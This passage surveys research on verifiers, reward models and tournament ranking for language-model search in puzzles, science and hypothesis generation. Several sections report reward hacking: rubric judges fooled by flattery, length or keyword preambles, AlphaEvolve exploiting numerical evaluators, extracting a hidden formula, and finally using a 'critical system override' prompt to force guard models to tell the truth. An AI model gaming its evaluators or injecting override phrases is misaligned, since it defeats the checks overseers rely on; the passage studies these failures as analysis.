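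Neural networks can sometimes learn to apply puzzle rules without error. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) describes one that completed four-colour problems on a graph of 20 points. All its colourings were valid, and it never ruled out a valid colouring. However, the training and test problems used the same graph.

### Errors in translating the clues

A clue checker needs the clues translated from English into a form that a program can apply, and the translation can be wrong. In Lin and colleagues' formula for clue 4, if the cook lives in house k, where k is less than 3, then the person in house k + 1 drinks milk. The formula doesn't rule out a cook in house 3, who can't live to the left of anyone. A footnote in the paper adds such positional limits, but a program that used only the printed formulas would accept four grids, three of them wrong. One of the wrong grids has Eric, Peter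 and Arnold in houses 1, 2 and 3, the same arrangement that the false claim about Arnold led to in the SymStep example.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the clues of their grid puzzles into code, checked the translations by hand and confirmed that every known solution passed. Testing known solutions catches rules that are too strict but misses rules that are too loose, such as the formula for clue 4, because a loose rule accepts the correct grid as well as wrong ones.

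Counting the solutions would expose that formula, since a ZebraLogic puzzle should have only one. When Usmanova and colleagues converted ZebraLogic clues for their own solver, they excluded puzzles that had several solutions. Lin and colleagues' generator guarantees a single solution, so the conversion probably introduced the extra ones.

If the known solution passes and no other grid does, the translated rules accept only the right answer. Running both tests requires knowing the solution in advance, so they are useful for building a benchmark but not for solving a new puzzle.

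If the translation is right, a conventional solver can often find the answer without a language model. Lin and colleagues used the solver Z3 to measure how hard their puzzles were. Puzzles are therefore more useful as a way to study verifiers than as a practical application of language-model search.

Some systems also have to translate the model's reasoning into a form that code can check. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model works in free text while a separate run of the same model periodically extracts the current state, such as the moves made so far in a maze. Ordinary code then checks that state. If it finds a violation, the system discards the text written since that point and gives the model feedback. After five failed corrections, it returns "No solution".

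Bhat and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on benchmarks with mathematical or logical rules. They guarantee that every returned answer obeys the rules, except when there are extraction errors. In a maze, for example, the code checks the wrong path if the extracted moves differ from the ones the model made.

A language model can also write the checking code from rules in ordinary English. One version of the system adds Lean proofs that the code matches a formal statement of the rules. A person still has to compare that statement with the English rules, as with the formal statement of a theorem.

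## Science questions that have an answer key

Unlike a logic puzzle, a science question usually depends on facts it doesn't state. To calculate the energy needed to warm 2 kg of water by 10 °C, for example, the solver has to know that water needs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, which gives 84 kJ. A solver who uses the figure for ice, about 2.1, gets 42 kJ. The arithmetic is correct, so a verifier can catch the mistake only if it has the right figure for water.

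### Beam search in ten subjects

Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, spanning mathematics, science, medicine and logic. With a beam of width k, they kept k partial solutions and tried k continuations of each, so their widest search (k = 4) had up to 16 candidates per step.

They compared the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained only on mathematics problems, with a second scorer, *perplexity*, which is lower when the generator assigns its own text a higher probability. Perplexity takes almost no compute, and the search selected for low values. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over subjects.

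| Generator and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

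From width 1 to width 4, the PRM raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points, and more than half of each gain came at width 2. Perplexity changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. The size of the two declines is uncertain because the standard error for Llama at width 4 is 3.4 points, but a decline is plausible because a model can be very confident in a familiar misconception.

These choices can be close. On one high-school biology question, Mistral produced one candidate with the wrong answer, C, and another with the right answer, A. Their perplexity scores were −3.0405 and −3.0496, so the search chose C by 0.009. A beam of four would normally keep both candidates, but both had already given an answer, so this was probably the final choice, which keeps only the candidate with the top score.

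In that subject, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections, which Dalal and colleagues describe as nearly random choice. But a narrow margin does no harm when the two candidates are equally good, as when one rewords the other. On 25 questions that a single sample got right and the width-4 search got wrong, they also found that the search's solution consistently had the higher score. This is weak evidence of a particular fault in the verifier, because a search for high scores will usually find higher ones than a single sample does, whether or not its answer is right.

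A beam width of 4, the widest tested, is too narrow to show where the PRM starts to fail. All three generators were most accurate at that width, so the useful-pool formula gives only a lower bound of 4 on the limit. Wider beams would have taken too much compute, since each run at width 4 took about a week on one GPU for a single subject.

### The same PRM against a majority vote

The gains from the PRM are also measured against a single answer, although the search generates far more text. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter baseline, a plain majority vote over 16 solutions. They took questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice benchmark, and had Llama-3.1-8B write the 16 solutions to each. They then weighted the votes by PRM scores. The next table shows how many points the weighting added.

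| Subject | Math-Shepherd PRM | Qwen2.5-Math PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| History | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| All 14 subjects | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Both PRMs helped on questions solved mostly by calculation and did almost nothing for biology or history. A majority vote might therefore have achieved much of the improvement that Dalal and colleagues found, though the questions and search methods differ.

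Training on other subjects helps. Zeng and colleagues trained a PRM on step labels from all 14 subjects. In law, it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM.

### Four verifiers and up to 128 solutions

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran a much wider test on the same 14 subjects, with up to 128 solutions per question. It compared an ordinary ORM and PRM with two generative verifiers. The *generative ORM* writes a critique of the whole solution and ends with "Yes" or "No". The solution's score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten critiques. The *generative PRM* writes a verdict on each step and accepts the solution only if every step passes.

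In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier work. The ordinary PRM selected better solutions than the ordinary ORM, and both generative verifiers outperformed it, with the generative ORM slightly ahead. But across the 14 subjects, the ordinary ORM did about as well as the ordinary PRM, and the generative PRM fell well behind. The generative ORM was the best overall and was not notably weak in any subject. The pattern also held for solutions from four other generators, with 16 solutions per question.

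The change of subject may not fully explain the reversal, because the training labels changed too. In mathematics, both kinds of verifier learned from human step labels, and a solution counted as a positive example for the ORM only if every step was right. In the 14-subject test, the ORM learned from the answer key, while the PRM learned from another model's step labels. Lee and colleagues graded the selected answers with the key, so only the ORM had trained on exactly what the test measured.

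In the 14-subject test, the generative ORM was also trained on about 172,000 critiques and the generative PRM on about 94,000. In mathematics, the two had nearly equal numbers of training critiques.

The generative ORM is prompted to check the solution step by step, so in that sense it is a step-level verifier too. Unlike other step-level verifiers, it can detect a mistake and still answer "Yes" if a later step corrects it.

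Lee and colleagues analyse which verifier selects best, and leave open whether accuracy would eventually fall with larger pools.

### Longer solutions and repaired mistakes

Their first explanation for the PRMs' poor results is that a long solution gives a PRM more chances to make a mistake. If every step has to pass, a PRM that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps accepts a flawless 40-step solution only 45% of the time.

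Lee and colleagues also prove a theorem about this. Let f be the true probability that a solution is correct, f̂ the PRM's score for it, and T the number of steps. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\log \hat f-\log f)^2\right] \ge (\sigma^2-2\gamma)\,T$$

where σ² is the least variance that the PRM's error has at any step, and γ limits how much the errors at different steps can cancel. The error therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. With independent errors of about 10% per step, the score is typically off by a factor of 1.4 after 10 steps and 1.9 after 40. For ORMs, they derive a limit on the error that doesn't depend on T.

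The theorem's assumptions are fairly strong:

| Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| If the final step is correct, so are all the earlier ones | Not in 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, the mathematics benchmark they used |
| The solution's score is the product of its step scores | Not for the ordinary PRM in the experiments, which used the minimum |
| Every step adds some error, and the errors mostly don't cancel | Plausible, since PRMs tend to make similar errors on similar text |
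| An ORM's random error has a limit that doesn't depend on length | Unproved, and close to the conclusion itself |

The second assumption matters because errors at different steps don't accumulate in a minimum as they do in a product. Together they can shift the minimum by no more than the largest single error. The lowest of many noisy scores still tends to fall as steps are added, so long solutions remain at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the theorem implies.

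The experiments support the explanation better for the generative PRM than for the ordinary one. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse at judging final answers relative to the ORMs. Lee and colleagues also compared average solution length with each PRM's gain over a majority vote across 14 subjects. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM but only −0.06 for the ordinary PRM. With so few subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 could easily be chance, so the ordinary PRM's gains show no clear relation to length. Harder questions also tend to have longer solutions, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of length and difficulty.

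Solutions with at least one wrong step and a correct final answer break the first assumption. Lee and colleagues call them "aha" solutions, after the moment when a reasoning model detects its own mistake. Both PRMs did particularly badly on them. A larger base model made the ORMs better at these solutions and the PRMs worse, perhaps because a larger PRM learns more reliably to treat every step after a wrong one as wrong.

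It's debatable whether this is a failure. The category includes genuine corrections, but it would also include the careless solution to 3(x + 2) = x + 10, where two mistakes cancel. A PRM should reject that solution, yet the test counts the rejection as an error because the final answer is right. Accepting such solutions is useful to a user who only wants the answer, while a stricter PRM may be better for one who needs sound reasoning.

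The ORMs might have accepted these solutions simply because they recognised the answers. To test this, Lee and colleagues kept each final step and replaced the earlier steps with ones from other solutions. The ORMs became much less accurate, so their output had depended on the earlier steps.

### Step labels from another model

The second explanation is that the PRMs were trained on bad labels. Human experts in law or medicine are expensive, so Zeng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B the correct answers and had it find the first bad step, if any, in each of 84,000 solutions. They checked 90 of these solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the "all correct" verdicts and 70% of the "contains an error" verdicts. They then estimated that about 75% of the solutions had the right label.

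Removing the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt cut agreement on the "all correct" solutions from 83% to 7%. Because both were removed at once, it isn't clear which mattered more, but the labelling model may have depended heavily on the answer key. If so, some of its labels reflect whether a step leads to the right answer choice more than whether the step is true.

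Lee and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by randomly flipping some human step labels in the mathematics data. The ordinary PRM was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while the generative PRM was much more robust. Label noise is therefore a plausible explanation for the ordinary PRM's results, but it doesn't explain why the generative PRM did worst.

Random flips are also less harmful than the errors a labelling model is likely to make. If the model treats the figure for ice as correct for water, it will approve that step in every solution that includes it. The PRM then learns to score the mistake as correct, and a wider search will find more solutions that contain it.

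For the generative PRM, Lee and colleagues blame how they built its training set. They had a model write critiques and kept only those whose step verdicts matched the labels. A long solution has more steps where a verdict can differ from the label, so the filter removed more of the long solutions, and the PRM was trained mostly on solutions shorter than those in the test.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* measured the difference in lengths with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of lengths has to shift to match another. The distance from the test set was 0.2 before filtering, 0.5 for the generative ORM's data and 3.1 for the generative PRM's. In engineering, the PRM's distance was 12.7. Subjects with a larger distance tended to have smaller gains, with a correlation of −0.63. A later version of the paper relaxed the filter, which reduced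 the PRM's overall distance to 2.0, still far above the ORM's.

### Checking steps with tools

When a step is a calculation, a program can do part of the verifier's work. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, using TPBench, a set of physics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. A language model split each solution into steps, about eight on average, and wrote a script in the algebra program SymPy for 83% of the steps. It then compared the scripts' results with the solution and accepted or rejected the whole solution.

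The next table shows the percentage of problems solved with 50 attempts each. In the third column, the generator judged its own solutions without SymPy.

| Generator and difficulty | One attempt | Judges itself | Majority vote | SymPy verifier | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 3 | 52.5 | 18.2 | 72.7 | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 35.7 | 57.1 | 85.7 |
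| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 63.3 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 36.4 | 54.5 | 63.6 |

Each level has only 11 or 14 problems, so one problem is worth 7 to 9 percentage points. At level 5, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead with SymPy over the majority vote is two problems, six against four.

At level 3, self-judging lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 18.2%, partly because Gao and colleagues first removed duplicate answers. Suppose 26 of the 50 attempts agree on the right answer and the other 24 give 12 different wrong ones. A random attempt is right 52% of the time, but a random choice among the 13 distinct answers is right only 8% of the time. The self-judge could therefore have chosen among the distinct answers better than chance and still scored below a single attempt. The SymPy verifier worked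 from the same reduced list, which makes its 81.8% more impressive.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the SymPy verifier's accuracy rose with the number of attempts and was levelling off at 50. This is some of the better evidence that a wider search can help in science, at least at this scale.

SymPy handles algebra, derivatives and integrals well. It can only partly check approximations, and the verifier couldn't use it for general tensor calculations or advanced path integrals, which are common in research-level physics. The verifier sometimes rejected correct solutions because it couldn't check these steps. SymPy also can't detect a wrong physical constant. It would confirm that 2 × 10 × 2.1 = 42 even though the sample is water and 2.1 is the wrong specific heat for it.

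Checking facts requires other tools, such as databases and literature searches, and some of these are slow. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM to judge steps that use such tools without rerunning the tools. In the training data, a step got a negative label if its code failed or its search returned nothing. The other steps got their labels from rollouts, and a language model checked how they used the tools.

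On biology steps with tool calls, the untrained base model judged 51% correctly and Sci-PRM judged 76% correctly, both in under a second. The base model reached 86% when it could run the code, but doing so took almost five minutes per query, mostly because outside services were slow.

Across biology, chemistry and physics, only 48% of the tool steps that Sci-PRM approved were correct. It approved about 27% of the wrong tool steps and rejected about 33% of the right ones. Zhao and colleagues stress that general-purpose judges score much lower on tool steps than on other steps, with GPT-5-Mini's F1 falling from 0.83 to 0.53. Much of that drop comes from the much smaller share of tool steps that are correct, which also lowers the F1 of random guessing from 0.61 to 0.35.

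Sci-PRM did better than the other models at spotting invented references. It rejected 88% of fabricated papers, though it also rejected 46% of real ones.

Zhao and colleagues then used Sci-PRM to choose among eight solutions from Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows scores on four science benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One solution | Majority of 8 | Sci-PRM's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSEarth (earth science) | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
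| BioProBench (laboratory protocols) | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 74.6 |
| Mol-Instructions (proteins and molecules) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 44.2 | 56.7 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 72.8 |

Sci-PRM beat the majority vote by about two points on each benchmark. A perfect selector would have gained three to seven times as much, so Sci-PRM still failed to select most of the correct solutions that the vote missed.

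These results all use eight candidates, and there is no best-of-n curve to show how performance changes with more. Sci-PRM scores a whole solution by adding up the step scores and subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, so any step that scores above the penalty raises the total, even if it is useless. A larger pool might therefore favour solutions with many safe, unnecessary steps.

### What multiple choice hides

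MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. Sixteen random guesses include the right letter 81% of the time, and 128 include it almost always. Coverage is therefore very weak evidence of whether a generator can solve these questions.

Guessing also corrupts rollout labels. If eight completions guess at random on a ten-option question, Math-Shepherd's hard rule would label even a bad step "good" 57% of the time. Requiring a minimum success rate, as Zhao and colleagues do, reduces the problem.

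The answer options also help the solver. A solver who calculates 42 kJ and doesn't find it on the list will look for the mistake. But if the question writer has included 42 kJ as a trap, many wrong solutions will agree on the same letter. A majority vote then becomes less reliable, and so does a verifier that makes the same mistake.

A verifier may also be able to answer the question itself and only check each solution for the right letter. It would then select well on multiple-choice tests without being able to tell a sound step from a false one. The test with replaced steps makes this less likely for Lee and colleagues' ORMs, but it used mathematics problems, which had no lettered options.

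Numerical answers are much harder to guess. But *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of derivations in theoretical physics, notes that a matching number doesn't make the argument behind it valid.

### When the key is wrong

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists. They converted the answers to numbers because a language model comparing formulas could make mistakes. The strongest system they tested, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web.

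Astra's score was lower at first. Several of its answers didn't match the key, but when the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Two other problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues had to accept more than one answer.

Checking only the disagreements can miss errors that the specialist and the model share. Shared errors are a real possibility here because some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

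Errors in the answer key matter more as generators improve. Suppose 4% of the key's answers are wrong. If a generator solves half the problems, only about 4% of its answers that are marked wrong are actually correct. If it solves 98% of them, about 66% are. At that level, a verifier that picks the correct answer can look worse than one that picks the key's wrong answer.

Errors in the answer key do more damage when developers use the key as the final check in a search, as they often do to collect training solutions. If the key is wrong on a problem, the search rejects every correct solution and continues until it finds one that reaches the key's wrong answer, which becomes more likely with more samples.

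## Open-ended scientific questions

A new research hypothesis has no known answer to check it against, and testing it can take months, so a system that writes hundreds of hypotheses needs a faster way to choose among them. Usually a language model makes the choice, either by scoring each hypothesis against a list of criteria (a *rubric*) or by comparing hypotheses in pairs.

### How a tournament ranks hypotheses

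*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system made up of several copies of Google's Gemini model with different instructions. A scientist states a goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia. One component writes hypotheses, another reviews them with the help of web searches, and a third runs a tournament that compares them in pairs.

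In each match, a model compares two hypotheses and picks the better one. For high-ranking hypotheses, it first writes out a debate about their novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-ranked ones get a single, shorter comparison.

The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating R_A has this chance of beating one with rating R_B:

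$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After each match, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move when the win is unexpected. In Co-Scientist, every hypothesis starts at 1,200. If a match can move at most 32 points, a win between two new hypotheses moves 16. A hypothesis at 1,400 gains about 8 points if it beats one at 1,200, and loses about 24 if it is beaten.

Points only move from one hypothesis to another, so the ratings measure how the hypotheses in the tournament compare with each other, and a false one will finish first if they are all false.

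The tournament also influences what the system writes next. One component writes improved versions of the leading hypotheses, and another summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other components' instructions.

Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten equal parts and compared the judge's ratings of hypotheses from each part, averaged over 203 research goals. Later hypotheses had higher ratings, and on a harder set of 15 goals the ratings showed no sign of levelling off. The later hypotheses may well have been better, but ratings would also rise if the system were only learning to write what the judge rates highly.

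A judge can prefer an argument for reasons unrelated to its truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters' Elo ratings rose significantly with the length of their arguments. Persuasive debaters still helped judges find the truth, but one side in those debates was defending the right answer, whereas two competing hypotheses can both be wrong.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) runs the same debate tournament with two kinds of rating to separate persuasion from correctness. One rating rewards a debater for winning, and the other rewards debaters for reaching the correct answer together. The second requires questions with known answers, so a tournament of untested hypotheses can only use something like the first.

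### Checking the ratings

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on questions with known answers. On the hardest part of GPQA, higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions. So the ratings contain information about correctness, at least on questions experts have already settled.

The component that reviews hypotheses was a much weaker judge of correctness. On a test set that the developers built themselves, it had a 0.521 chance of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. This rose to 0.597 when the reviewer received lessons from earlier reviews. On GPQA, the chance was 0.629 without those lessons and 0.634 with them.

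Access to web search lowered the reviewer's average novelty score for ideas from published papers, from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38.

Experts also ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had written which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals the difference could easily be due to chance. In contrast, four model judges all ranked Co-Scientist first on a set of 15 goals that included these 11. Language models may share preferences that experts don't have, much as graders of written proofs share blind spots.

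### What happened in the laboratory

Gottweis and colleagues also report laboratory tests of some proposals.

| Proposals | Who chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 existing drugs for leukaemia | Oncologists, from the 30 top-ranked | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| 3 drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against leukaemia | Experts, from the top-ranked | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| 7 drug combinations for leukaemia | Co-Scientist proposed them | 5 worked better together in one cell line, 3 in another, 2 in both |
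| 3 targets for treating liver scarring | Experts, from the top-ranked | Drugs for 2 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |

KIRA6, the successful drug in the second row, had mixed results. It halved growth in one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in a non-leukaemia control line. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so they were less sensitive than the control.

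These results are useful for a system that produces candidates in days, but they provide little evidence about the ranking because Gottweis and colleagues tested no low-ranked or randomly chosen proposals for comparison. Many drugs inhibit cultured cells at some concentration, and the experts' choices may have contributed as much as the tournament did.

A test in bacterial genetics is better evidence for the ranking. Researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, which they had already worked out but not published. Its top-ranked hypothesis, that these pieces use the tails of different viruses, matched their finding. But this is a single case, and the researchers knew the question had a discoverable answer.

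### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them distinct

A larger pool helps only if it contains new ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, all about new ways to prompt language models. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its text was very similar to an earlier idea's, and only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, so generating more would have added very little.

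To find a way to rank the ideas, they tested several models on 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, both rewritten as proposals, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

Si and colleagues then ran a tournament that paired papers with similar records and gave each paper a point per win. The table shows the average scores that ICLR's human reviewers had given the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked papers.

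| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
| Bottom ten | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |

Nearly all of the widening in the gap, which Si and colleagues cite as evidence that the ranker works, comes from the bottom row. More rounds made the ranker better at finding weak papers, but its top-ranked papers were about as good after six rounds as after one. A search that returns only the winner would have gained nothing from the extra comparisons.

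This is partly because a few rounds can't separate the best papers from one another. About half of the undefeated papers win each round, so roughly 37 of the 1,200 would still be undefeated after five rounds.

The rankers did much worse on the research ideas themselves. Si and colleagues tested how well other judges could distinguish the quarter of ideas that expert reviewers had rated highest from the quarter they had rated lowest. Claude's pairwise ranker was right 53.3% of the time, and four other model judges scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. All five scores are consistent with a test set of 60 ideas, on which Claude would have got 32 right, two more than expected from guessing.

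The experts hardly agreed with one another either. When half of the reviewers picked the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of the ICLR papers. The models' low scores therefore partly reflect how hard it is for anyone to judge an idea before seeing results.

Models and experts may also use different criteria. The experts' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written paper reviews focus on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

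### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts rated the AI-written ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. To find out whether the AI's ideas also led to better research, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and then wrote short papers. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

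| Rating | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but they ended up scoring lower. The final gap isn't statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more than the human ideas' scores did.

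Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they could see that the method didn't beat a simple baseline, or that the experiments lacked an important comparison.

Some AI proposals were also too ambitious for a small project. In six of them, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human participants, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. The researchers also spent about 17% less time on AI ideas than on human ones, which may have contributed to the drop, though reviewers rated the code for both equally good.

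Ratings before and after the experiments were mostly weakly correlated, and for the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. A search that selects the most exciting-sounding proposals could therefore be selecting for excitement that disappeared once somebody tried them.

All the ideas came from a 2024 model and covered one narrow area of research. Newer models may produce better ideas, but they may also be better at making weak ideas sound good.

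### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric divides a vague judgement into smaller ones. For an experimental plan, the criteria might include whether there is a control group, whether the sample is large enough and whether the plan addresses other explanations. Using a rubric makes a judge more consistent, but it also gives a search specific criteria to optimise for. For example, a plan can earn the point for controls just by including the sentence "We will include appropriate controls".

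*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is correct.

Much of the 2026 work on exploiting rubrics concerns training instead of search. Search can't teach a generator to exploit a rubric, but it can select samples that already do. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to meet the wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models that fooled the judge by writing long assessments of their own work. It also cites a finding that errors are especially serious among the highest scores, where best-of-n makes its selections.

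*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) does give an example from a search. An optimiser tried different prompts for a software agent and kept those that a model judge scored well. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser selected a prompt that added a meaningless preamble full of them to every explanation.

The developers had checked this kind of judge against human labels. It matched the labels on 80% of the 15 cases they used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include those 15, it matched on about 41% of the rest.

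### Does a wider search lead to better experiments?

Neither Gottweis and colleagues nor Si and colleagues measured how experimental success changes with the size of the search. Co-Scientist's ratings rose during a run, but they came from the system's own judge. Si and colleagues compared the results of up to six tournament rounds with human review scores and counted distinct ideas as the pool grew to 4,000. It is only an inference that a larger pool of hypotheses would produce winners that look better without succeeding more often in experiments.

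A drug-screening laboratory could test this fairly cheaply. A system like Co-Scientist would rank existing drugs by their predicted effectiveness against each of 90 cancer cell lines. For each line, the laboratory would then test a randomly chosen drug and the tournament winners from pools of 10, 100 and 1,000, without experts filtering the list or knowing which drug was which. A drug would count as a success if it stopped the cancer cells at a dose that spared healthy ones.

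That makes 360 tests, enough to tell a 30% success rate from a 50% one fairly reliably. If success kept rising with pool size, the tournament would be finding better drugs, but if it levelled off or fell while ratings kept rising, the extra search would only be finding more persuasive proposals. The same experiment with research ideas, at 103 hours each, would take about 37,000 hours.

### Questions that a program can score

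For some open questions, a program can measure how good a proposed answer is, so they don't need a model judge. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 such problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that search for a mathematical object, an evaluator scores what they find, and the model modifies the best programs.

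One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The evaluator only has to compare distances between whole-number coordinates, so it can be exact. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points. Earlier researchers had suspected that such a set existed but hadn't found one in months of trying.

Other problems involve continuous quantities, which a program can often only approximate. The first problem the team tried was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score.

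For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the curve equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else, the evaluator will estimate an area of 1, but the true area is 0.

The researchers could recognise the false scores because mathematicians had already proved an upper limit of 0.411. Without such a limit, they might have mistaken a slightly inflated score for a discovery.

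To fix this, they propose allowing only bounded step functions, which are flat on intervals of fixed width. For these functions, the overlap changes linearly between whole-interval shifts, so a program can find its exact minimum by checking a finite number of shifts. Georgiev and colleagues didn't rerun this problem with the restriction, but it worked well on several related problems.

They blocked other loopholes in advance:

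| Task | Loophole | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Find a convex polygon in which every vertex is equally far from four others | Crowd some vertices together | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
| Arrange cylinders so that they all touch | Use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding | Require all contacts to lie inside a fixed cube |
| Place points without forming certain convex polygons | Put points almost on top of each other or almost in a line | Give the lowest possible score |
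| Find a function whose last change of sign comes early | Exploit rounding errors | Use a slower evaluator with exact fractions |

Georgiev and colleagues varied the breadth of the search on one problem from 2 to 20 parallel threads. With more threads, AlphaEvolve beat the best known result sooner but at a higher total cost. They didn't measure how breadth affects cheating, though a wider search would presumably find loopholes sooner too.

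A surprising score can be legitimate. On one problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the researchers thought was the complete answer. When they examined the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. This led them to conjecture two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

An executable scorer loses much of its advantage if it depends on a language model. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to guess a hidden function by questioning a small language model with access to it. AlphaEvolve learned to phrase its questions so that the model leaked the formula. The researchers then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, but many of its answers were wrong.

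In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by questioning three guards, some of whom might lie, to find a $110 prize. Small language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the questions confused the models. After trying simpler wording, AlphaEvolve told the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth. That prompt earned the full $110, as the logically perfect strategy would have if the guards had followed the rules.

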